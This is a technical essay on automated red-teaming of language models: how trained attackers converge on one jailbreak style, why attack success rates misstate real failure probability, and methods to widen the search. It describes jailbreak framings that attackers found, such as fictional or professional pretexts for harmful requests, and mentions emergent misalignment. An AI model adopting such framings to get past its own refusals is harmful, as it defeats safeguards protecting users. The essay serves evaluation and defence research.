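# When Adversarial Search for Model Failures Misses Whole Failure Modes

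## What an adversarial search finds and what it is asked to measure

Adversarial search means deliberately looking for cases in which an AI model fails. Practitioners usually call it red-teaming, a term the US military used formally as early as the 1960s for modelling Soviet behaviour. The attacker may be a group of human testers, a second language model trained to write provoking prompts, or an optimization algorithm that alters an input step by step until the model fails. Engineers run similar searches on car and aircraft software, using simulated disturbances instead of prompts.

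Developers and regulators want to learn from an adversarial search how many kinds of failure a model has and how often users will encounter them, as well as see individual examples. Because the search is rewarded for finding failures, it can keep returning to the one kind it has already found. A failure probability computed from its results can then be far too low even though the reported error is small. Judging whether this has happened starts with distinguishing several quantities that people often confuse.

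### Finding, listing and estimating

Adversarial search is used for three different tasks: finding one failure, listing the kinds of failure, and estimating how probable failure is in use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally defines two of these. *Falsification* means finding any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification, so one counterexample is enough. *Failure probability estimation* means computing the expected frequency of violations under a probability model of the disturbances. The survey places a further task between these two, finding the single most likely failure, which needs the probability model but returns only one failure. It does not treat listing the kinds of failure as a separate task, though it describes falsification as useful for discovering unknown kinds.

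Testers of generative AI often leave the purpose of a red-teaming exercise vague. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues list questions to settle before an exercise starts, including whether it should illustrate a few vulnerabilities, identify a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one.

Finding a failure once proves that it exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red-teaming of this "existence proof" type needs no numbers. But it tells us very little about which other failures exist, because a search rewarded for success gets the same reward for finding a failure the hundredth time as for finding a new one. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept probing one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic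 Inference* (2023) reports that automated falsification also tends to converge on a single failure mode.

A failure found by adversarial search is even weaker evidence about probability, because the searcher chose the case for failing, regardless of how often ordinary users would encounter it. A long list of failures doesn't help much either, since twenty kinds could together be rarer than one in a billion, while a single kind could affect one user in fifty. If failures are common enough, counting them in a representative sample of use gives an estimate of their probability, even when nobody knows what kinds they are.

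### The failure event and the two distributions

The *failure event* is the set of inputs or outputs that a fixed test classifies as failures. The test may be a program, a human reviewer with written criteria or, very often, another language model acting as judge. The test must stay fixed because switching to a judge that also flags borderline answers would make the event larger and more probable even if the model hadn't changed.

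Judges also make mistakes, and for rare failures the mistakes can swamp everything else. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Put in a true rate of one in a million and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The measured rate comes out near one in a thousand, and almost all of it is judge error.

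The *deployment distribution* is the probability distribution of inputs and outputs in actual use. The *total failure probability* is the probability of the failure event under that distribution, summed over all failure modes.

Developers can sample from something close to this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI draws user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that point, and has the model awaiting release write the next reply. The sample leaves out enterprise customers, programmers who reach the model through its API, and conversations with file attachments, and the opening turns come from people who were talking to an earlier model. Strictly, a failure probability computed this way applies only to the kind of use the sample covers.

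The *attack distribution* is the distribution from which a trained or optimized attacker draws its attempts. The *attack success rate* is the share of those attempts that cause a failure.

Suppose a million people each send one message to an assistant, and on average one of them encounters a certain failure, so the total failure probability is 10^-6. An attacker trained against the assistant has found this failure and triggers it in 90% of its attempts, so the attack success rate is 0.9. Both numbers are correct, although the attack success rate is 900,000 times the total failure probability.

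No fixed factor converts between the attack success rate and the total failure probability. Training the attacker for longer may raise its success rate from 0.9 to 0.99 without making users any more or less safe. Now suppose that the assistant has a second failure, which one user in a thousand meets and which the attacker never tries to trigger. This makes the total failure probability about a thousand times higher but leaves the attack success rate at 0.9.

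Published success rates are also hard to interpret because they often count goals instead of attempts. A goal might be "get instructions for a phishing website", and the attacker may try many times before the evaluator scores it. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one method had 392 tries per goal and the other had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of an attack's apparent strength can come from repetition.

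Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the sampling protocol together. Kaur adds that if an attacker would succeed 90% of the time against both a dangerous model and an acceptable one, its success or failure doesn't help show which one is being tested.

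### From attacks to a probability

The direct way to estimate the total failure probability is *plain sampling*, which means drawing from the deployment distribution and counting failures. Its drawback is that rare failures require many draws. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/ε draws when the failure has probability ε. For the one-in-a-million failure above, that is a hundred million draws. A smaller sample with no failures still gives an upper bound on the probability, though often a loose one.

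*Importance sampling* draws instead from another distribution, the *proposal*, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the distortion. Let x stand for one complete interaction, input and output together. Write p(x) for its probability under the deployment distribution, q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and F for the failure event. Each draw gets an *importance weight*

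w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate from n draws is the average of weight times failure indicator:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × 1[x_i ∈ F]

The indicator 1[x_i ∈ F] equals 1 if draw i is a failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal makes a draw a thousand times too common, that draw has a weight of 1/1000.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated runs equals the true probability. The proof takes two lines. The expected value of a single term is

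Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × 1[x ∈ F] = Σ p(x) × 1[x ∈ F]

where both sums run over every x that the proposal can produce. The q's cancel, and what remains is the deployment probability of all the failures within the proposal's reach.

The sum equals the total failure probability only if q(x) > 0 for every failure with p(x) > 0, meaning that the proposal must give some probability to every failure that can occur in use. Since nobody knows in advance where all the failures lie, Owen recommends the stricter "safe harbour" rule of giving positive probability to everything the original distribution can produce, failure or not.

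The attacker from the example can serve as a proposal if its probabilities are known. If its successful attempts are spread over the failing cases in the same proportions as real use, each success has a weight of 10^-6 / 0.9, or about 1.11 × 10^-6. Nine draws in ten contribute that amount and the tenth contributes nothing, so the average is 10^-6, the correct rate for this failure. But the attacker never tries the second failure, which one user in a thousand meets. When that failure is included, the expected estimate is still 10^-6, about a thousandth of the true rate, because even correct weights can't account for cases that are never drawn.

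Meeting the condition may not be enough in practice. If the proposal gives some region of failures one chance in a billion, a run of ten thousand draws will almost certainly contain nothing from it, and the estimate from that run will miss those failures even though the estimator is unbiased. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use "under-coverage" for a proposal that gives too little probability to failures that matter under the original distribution.

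In practice, calculating the weight also requires numerical values for both p(x) and q(x). A human tester cannot state the probability that they would have typed a given sentence, so reweighting cannot turn their success rate into a failure probability.

### Variation in inputs and variation in outputs

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. A failure in use can therefore result from an unusual input, an unlucky random output, or a combination of the two.

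Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate the two with the *elicitation probability* of a query: the probability that one sampled answer to that fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. The average of this quantity over the queries in the deployment distribution is the total failure probability for a single interaction. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1, ..., p_n, the probability of at least one failure is

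1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ... (1 − p_n)

Very different models can have the same values for both figures. One model might always fail on one query in a million and never on the rest, while another fails on every query with a probability of one in a million. Each has a total failure probability of 10^-6 and about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million queries. A search over prompts can find the queries that make the first model fail, but no prompt is worse than any other for the second, so its failure will turn up only if somebody samples about a million answers. One harmless answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

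Methods for estimating how likely rare failures are in language models tend to treat either the input or the model's choice of output as random, but not both. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study random inputs to a model that always picks its top-scoring next token, so only the input varies by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix the query and estimate the probability of a harmful answer to it, and Yang and colleagues also fix the input. They add that finding an input that elicits a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

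Importance weights are also easier to compute when the search varies the answer than when it varies the prompt. With the prompt fixed, an answer's deployment probability is the product of the probabilities that the model itself assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), so anyone with access to those probabilities can compute it. When the prompt varies, the model's part cancels out of the weight, leaving the probability that a user would write the prompt divided by the probability that the attacker would. Nobody has a formula for the first of these probabilities. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by using artificial input distributions that they specify exactly, drawing each token independently. Logged conversations like those Williams and colleagues use provide samples from the real distribution, but they don't give the probability of a prompt that an attacker has invented.

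### What counts as one failure mode

A *failure mode*, for the purpose of judging a search, is a part of the failure event that the search can reach or miss as a whole. In practice people divide up failures in three ways:

- In the geometric sense, a mode is a region of input or output space: a cluster of failing cases with non-failing cases around it.
- In the causal sense, it is a set of failures with a shared cause inside the model.
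- In the topical sense, it is a subject category, such as fraud or self-harm.

What an adversarial search finds can differ greatly from what it is asked to measure, as glitch tokens show. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and glitch tokens are entries that make it respond as if it had read something else. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome" and "fort awesome". Given "fort awesome", the model correctly describes an icon library, but given "fortawesome", it describes a game about building forts. The researchers tested all 128,256 entries in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three simple tasks (repeating the string, spelling it and counting its characters), and the model failed at least one task for 22,026 of them.

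Grouped by geometry, these failures form thousands of modes, since a failing string can be one keystroke away from a string that works, but they may have only a few causes. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) trace many glitch tokens to one cause. Developers build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from different text, so some entries hardly ever appear in the model's training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because they typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary with a narrower test aimed at this cause, far less than the 17% that failed the three tasks in Llama. The tokens are a mix of usernames, code identifiers and a magazine title, and most wouldn't fit in a taxonomy of harms.

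Counts of failure modes can also differ because one list groups failures by cause and another by topic. A model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes misbehaves in unrelated areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links this to internal features that correspond to misaligned characters, among which one "toxic persona" feature has an especially strong effect. A list by topic would record many failure modes where a list by cause would record one or a few. The count by cause is a little uncertain, because Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identify several kinds of feature involved, including sarcasm and deception, and can switch the misbehaviour on or largely off by steering individual features.

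So a count of failure modes depends on the sense chosen, and the difference can be enormous. Software testers met this problem earlier in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports 57,142 crashing inputs that counted as "unique" because each took a different path through the program's code, yet nine patches fixed them all. Grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them gave a closer count, but still too high. It could also hide bugs. In five cases, a bug had produced only one crash, which was grouped with crashes from other bugs, so removing duplicates would have discarded the only evidence of that bug.

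Claims about coverage depend on how the failure event is divided into parts, but the total failure probability does not, as long as the parts cover the event without overlap. An attacker that edits one prompt a few characters at a time will tend to reach or miss whole regions, while one that works through a list of subjects will reach or miss whole topics. A search can visit every topic on its list and still miss a cause that produces failures in all of them.

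## How trained attackers settle on one kind of failure

A trained attacker is usually a language model that receives a harmful request, such as one for a fake news story that will cause panic, and writes a prompt to get the target model to comply. A judge scores the target's answer, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. In the simplest setup, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, however rare the prompt would be in use. The attack success rate can therefore rise while the attacker stops finding most of the ways the target fails. This is a form of *mode collapse*, a term also used for samplers trained to reproduce a known distribution.

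### The best policy under a success reward

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Write q0(a) for the probability that the starting model writes attack a, q(a) for the same probability under the attacker in training, and r(a) for the expected reward of a. The attacker then maximizes

J(q) = Σ q(a) r(a) − β Σ q(a) log[q(a) / q0(a)]

The first sum is the attack success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from q0 and equals zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

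The best policy, meaning the best choice of q, is

q*(a) = q0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = β[log q*(a) − log q0(a) + log Z]. Substituting this into J cancels the q0 terms and leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(a) log[q(a) / q*(a)]

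The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best policy.

For any two attacks a and b, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

q*(a) / q*(b) = [q0(a) / q0(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the starting model uses two strategies equally often, and the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 60%. With β = 0.05, the trained attacker uses the first strategy about 400 times as often as the second (exp(0.3/0.05) = e^6), even though the second still works more often than not. With β = 0.1, it would use the first about 20 times as often. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* as linear differences in reward becoming exponential differences in probability.

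The factor of 400 assumes that each individual attack of the first kind has a 90% chance of success, for example because the target samples its answers at random. If instead each attack either always works or never works, and 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second work, then all working attacks earn the same reward, and the ratio between the strategies is only about 1.5 to 1. The best policy is then almost exactly the starting model with its failed attacks thrown away, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

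Training may still not reach the filtered model, because a real network can't represent every distribution exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in a toy example with three successful outputs. The first keeps those outputs close to their starting proportions and succeeds 93% of the time. The second puts 88% of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98% of the time. With β = 0.05, the second policy scores higher because its extra five percentage points of success outweigh its larger penalty.

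### Strategies that succeed equally often

When two strategies earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, and the best policy uses them in the same ratio as the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β doesn't help a strategy the starting model rarely used. A strategy that starts out a thousand times rarer than an equally rewarded one stays a thousand times rarer.

Chance can also make a strategy rarer during training, and then very little brings it back. Without a KL penalty, every mix of fully successful attacks scores the same, so an attacker that repeats one prompt does as well as one that uses them all. A penalty pulls the attacker only weakly back toward the starting mix. If two equally successful strategies start at 50% each and drift to 99% and 1%, the KL divergence from the starting mix is about 0.64. With β = 0.005, that lowers the reward by about 0.003,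 the equivalent of about a third of a percentage point of success.

Small leads can even grow by themselves. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealized learner with one adjustable number per outcome. The logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

q(i) A(i) − q(j) A(j)

where A is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose one strategy makes up 30% of attempts and another 20%, both always succeed, and the remaining half of the attempts fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the two products are 0.15 and 0.10, and the more common strategy pulls further ahead although it is no better. The drift slows down as failed attempts disappear, but nothing in the reward reverses it.

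### Group-relative policy optimization

Many recent attackers learn through *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same request. The attacker writes a group of, say, 16 attacks, and the judge scores each one. Every attack then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the first trick that works on a hard request. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1.

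If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with k successes among G attempts, the update is a contrast between the successful and failed attempts, multiplied by

√(k(G − k)) / G

This factor is largest when half the attempts in a group succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. For s = 4% and G = 16, this is 52%, so the attacker learns nothing from about half the groups.

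Groups in which every attempt succeeds matter most for variety. If all 16 attempts in a group succeed, each gets an advantage of zero, whether they use the same trick or different ones. Training therefore doesn't reward an attacker that already succeeds reliably on a request for varying its approach. Rare strategies are also harder to learn, because the attacker learns only from what it tries, and a strategy that makes up 1% of attempts is absent from 85% of groups of 16.

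The factor of 400 does not carry over exactly to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's rescaled rewards and its form of the penalty make training settle on a different policy. Training still multiplies an attack's starting probability by a factor that grows with the attack's expected advantage, but not exponentially.

### Narrowing in three training runs

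Attackers trained with GRPO do settle on a narrow set of attacks in practice. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers at Microsoft that reached success rates of about 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in multi-turn conversations. When the researchers examined prompts from a single-turn version, almost all presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

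Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce and measure this narrowing. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Twice in each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from the results. The defender then trained to refuse a sample of the attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward was based only on success, with a KL weight of 0.005, and its instructions suggested no strategies. Each of three runs lasted 12 rounds, which gave 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

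After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An encoder turned each attack into a vector, placing texts with similar content close together. For request b after update u, let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors) over all pairs of valid attacks. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) is then

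ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

where update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks for a request are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Tava decided beforehand to count a run as narrowed if ADR and its whole 95% interval fell below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective.

All three runs met the criterion at the final check, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, but none had met it at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. The decline wasn't steady. In two runs the spread rose at first, to 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two in the second. Stopping at that point would have suggested that training makes attackers more varied.

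Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% to 85%, from 0% to 58%, and from 0% to 77%. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen the attacker keep improving.

The reported intervals are probably too narrow, because Tava chose when to stop after looking at the data. Budget was one reason for ending at round 12, but Tava made the decision after all three intervals had fallen below 0.75 at update 22. ADR also fluctuated, climbing from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in the first run. Stopping during a chance dip could make the final values look somewhat lower, but it can't easily explain the whole decline, since all three runs had first dropped below 0.75 by update 12.

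Part of the fall comes from length, because attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to lie closer together under this encoder. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final values to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals for these values reach slightly above 0.75, but all stay below 1.

### Where the narrowing begins

The attacker may settle on one kind of failure because the defender keeps changing. Each time the defender learns to refuse one kind of attack, fewer kinds still work. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava compared single runs of three procedures: the original, one that never updated the defender, and one that halved the attacker's learning rate.

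| | Defender updated | Defender frozen | Defender updated, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen defender, so narrowing doesn't require defender updates. Those updates seem to delay narrowing by about six attacker updates but not prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain, because the first two procedures were identical until the first defender update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point. Each defender update also lasted only about 12 optimizer steps, and heavier defender training might have a different effect.

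Tava places the likely origin of this narrowing between the judge's score and the attacker's next batch of attacks. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than valid attacks as a whole at all 72 updates. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded. Rewarding success therefore pushes the attacker toward a smaller region from the start.

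Late in the run with an updated defender, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. As in the worked example, a moderately better strategy had almost displaced one that still worked about half the time.

Throwing away failed attacks doesn't explain all of the narrowing. The frozen defender answered without randomness, so each attack either always worked or never did. In that situation, the ideal policy is close to the filtered model. During the first 12 updates of that run, successful attacks had between 79% and 92% of the spread of all attacks, yet ADR fell to about 50%. The two figures come from different sets of requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training narrowed the attacks much more than filtering alone would. One possible reason is the self-reinforcing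 leads that Sinha and colleagues describe.

Nobody has tested the causal chain directly. Tava didn't measure whether an update makes a particular successful attack more likely. In the earlier runs, when a broad family of strategies was overrepresented among the successes, its share of the next batch rose only weakly or not at all (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). Changing the reward, for example by adding a bonus for variety, would be a more direct test.

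### Spread of wording and coverage of failures

ADR measures how much the attacks for one request differ, whether or not they succeed. Hardly any attacks succeeded at the start, so the baseline of 1 mostly reflects the variety of failed attempts. As ADR fell, the attackers found failures on more topics. With eight attempts per request, the untrained attackers succeeded on 15% to 23% of the 26 requests, and the trained ones succeeded on all of them. The requests came from a fixed list, so neither result is evidence about topics outside it.

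Runs with similar ADR can also have very different mixes of strategies. The first and third runs both ended at 0.63. In the first, 79% of successful training attacks at the last update used fiction or hypothetical scenarios. In the third, that family made up 32%, and three others made up between 17% and 30% each. In another comparison, the mix of families became more even during a run while the attacks within each family grew more alike. The family labels came from the same encoder used to compute ADR, and no human checked them.

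A greater distance between attacks doesn't guarantee more strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues rewarded the attacker for less predictable wording, which raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. The attacks moved from novels to screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but every sampled prompt still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

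Even an accurate count of strategies would not show how many separate weaknesses the target has, because many different inputs can cause failures for the same reason, as with glitch tokens. Experiments on the target can help. For example, researchers can check whether training it to refuse one attack also stops another.

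## Ways to widen the search

Search designers can counter the narrowing in four main ways: reward the attacker for variety as well as success, keep a separate record for each kind of attack, sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing it, or retrain the target to refuse the attacks already found. Each has produced more varied attacks in at least one published experiment. A method used to estimate a failure probability should also be able to find failure modes that nobody listed as a category, or that a text encoder doesn't separate from the known ones.

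### Rewarding novelty

The simplest change adds a bonus to the reward:

reward = success + λ × novelty

Novelty is commonly measured as the average cosine distance between the new attack's embedding and those of other attacks. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the novelty bonus. Hong and colleagues brought this idea to language-model red-teaming in 2024.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tried such a bonus in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which aimed to build an attacker that could pursue goals it had never trained on. Their attacker, Qwen3-8B, received a goal in plain language, such as generating malware, with a specific example and a suggested way to disguise the request. It trained with GRPO, and a judge model scored the target's answers. Without a bonus, the attacker with the best validation score succeeded 85% of the time on its training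 goals, versus 34% for the untrained model. On held-out goals, which were scored by pattern-matching programs, it succeeded 29% of the time, versus 21% for the untrained model. Another trained attacker reached 38%. On average, the trained models' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

The researchers then added a bonus, weighted equally with success, for distance from a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model. In one configuration, the bonus slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out goals, and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the bonus, training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on its training goals. Each result comes from a single run with one weighting, so it is hard to say how often a bonus would help.

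With a fixed comparison set, an attacker can also collect the full bonus by repeating one unusual attack, because nothing compares its new attacks with each other. Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks from training with the bonus and couldn't identify any new features.

Comparing each attack with a growing history would close the loophole, but the measured novelty would still depend on the encoder. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that attackers could score well on embedding distance while concentrating on a few hazard categories. Their sample prompts from an attacker with a novelty bonus mention denial of service, remote code execution and privilege escalation, but all concern weaknesses in computer networks.

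A novelty bonus doesn't require a list of categories, so it can lead the attacker to a failure mode that nobody listed if the encoder places that mode far from earlier attacks. It would help much less with failures like the glitch token "fortawesome". An encoder may well place that string close to the harmless "fort awesome", so an attacker that has tried one would get little reward for trying the other.

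### Keeping an archive of attacks

*Quality-diversity search* keeps the best attack of each kind. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015, and a method called Rainbow Teaming applied it to language models in 2024. The designer first divides attacks into cells, for example by harm category and attack style. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an attack from the archive and alter it.
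2. Run the new attack on the target, score the answer and work out which cell the attack belongs to.
3. Store the attack if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the attack already there.

An attack competes only with others in its own cell, so one very successful trick can't displace weaker attacks elsewhere.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined an archive with trained attackers. Their grid had 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, giving 154 cells. Four attackers divided the styles among themselves, and every 400 training steps the algorithm reassigned each style, as far as possible, to an attacker that used it often. At each step, an attacker received a cell and wrote an attack for it. The reward was the average over the target's answers of

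P(category) × P(style) × P(unsafe)

where the three factors are the judges' probabilities that the attack and answer match the requested category, match the requested style, and are unsafe. A successful attack in the wrong cell therefore earns little.

The table shows the share of cells that each attacker filled for three targets. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximizes reward, and the next subsection covers GFlowNets.

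| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example attacks | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Then trained with REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Then trained as a GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on examples labelled by cell | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Full method with four specialized attackers | 96% | 98% | 98% |

After REINFORCE training, the attacker filled fewer cells than before, as expected given that other trained attackers also narrowed. An attacker fine-tuned to write for a named cell, without reinforcement learning, filled at least as many cells as one trained with GFlowNet. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to fill, and this is possible only for cells on the list.

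A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a failure either, because any attack counts towards coverage, however low its score. The average probability of "unsafe" across filled cells (the archive's total score divided by the number of filled cells) is about 0.69 for Llama, 0.62 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) therefore reports the share of cells the search has visited separately from the share in which it has found a failure.

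High coverage can also miss the worst failure. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities and repaired every cell that a search visited. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining severity was 0.62 of the original maximum. Between 55% and 82% coverage, it didn't fall at all. They also prove that the share of repaired cells alone can't guarantee any reduction in the worst severity, since an unrepaired cell may be the worst one. Likewise, a few unvisited cells could contain most of the failures that users meet.

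Even full coverage includes only the categories the designer listed. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their search to cover six preset threat categories. It found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, with at least one in every category, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. Missing a seventh kind of failure wouldn't have lowered the coverage score. Researchers can also plot coverage against search time, as *Manifold of Failure* (2026) does over 15,000 iterations per model, but a curve that levels off near 100% only shows that the search has nearly filled its grid.

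An archive search can still find a failure mode that isn't on its list. It will then store the attack in the nearest cell, where a higher-scoring attack of a familiar kind may replace it. The reward that Wang and colleagues use also discourages such attacks. If the judge rates an answer as certainly unsafe but divides its probability equally among five categories, the attack earns at most a fifth of the full reward. Designers can limit the loss of these attacks by saving every successful attack outside the archive, including those later replaced in it.

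### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Generative flow networks* (GFlowNets), which date from 2021, aim to produce each attack a with probability

q(a) = R(a) / Z

where R(a) is the attack's reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. If R is the success probability, an attack that works 90% of the time should appear only 1.5 times as often as one that works 60% of the time. With the KL-penalized reward and β = 0.05, the ratio was about 400 for attacks that were equally likely at the start.

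However, the GFlowNet attacker that Yun and colleagues build on uses a different reward:

R(a) = q0(a) exp(r(a)/β)

After division by Z, this is the same distribution as the best policy under the KL-penalized reward, so for the same β, the ratio is again about 400. Any advantage must come from the way the attacker trains. It minimizes

loss(a) = (log q(a) + log Z − log R(a))²

which is zero only when the attack has the right probability. Repeating a successful attack too often now increases the loss. The attacker can also keep learning from old attacks stored in a buffer.

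Nobody knows Z in advance, so the attacker has to estimate it during training, and bad estimates can cause mode collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs:

loss(a, b) = (log[q(a)/q(b)] − log[R(a)/R(b)])²

The normalizing constant Z cancels when the method compares two attacks. For attacks with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is about 31 if the attacker uses the first 400 times as often as the second, and zero if it uses the first 1.5 times as often, which matches the ratio of their rewards. The method ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since those differences may be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts with very unlikely tokens, because toxicity classifiers can assign scores of 0.2 or 0.3 to gibberish. It found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for an earlier GFlowNet, and had a success rate of 92%. Those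 134 attacks may still have only a few causes, as can happen with crashing inputs in fuzzing.

Neither loss requires a list of categories or an encoder, so a GFlowNet can in principle reach any mode the judge recognizes. But the attacker computes the loss only for attacks it has sampled or stored. If every attack in a batch is a variant of one trick, and all are equally likely and equally rewarded, the pairwise loss is zero even though whole modes are missing. Kwon and colleagues prove that only the correct distribution minimizes their loss, but the proof averages over everything the attacker could write, and a finite run samples only a tiny part of that. The rule against unlikely tokens may also exclude many glitch tokens, which are unlikely almost by definition.

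GFlowNet attackers can still produce a narrow range of prompts in practice. Nearly all the sample prompts that Yun and colleagues show from one such attacker are about finding out where somebody lives.

### Retraining the target

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, changes the target instead of the reward formula. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an attacker against the current target and save the prompts that produce harmful answers.
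2. Have the target write a refusal to each saved prompt.
3. Fine-tune the target on these refusals, so that the old attacks stop earning a reward.
4. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its buffer.

After the last round, a final attacker learns from the prompts saved in all rounds. A stricter version of this idea in rare-event theory uses explicit constraints to exclude regions already found.

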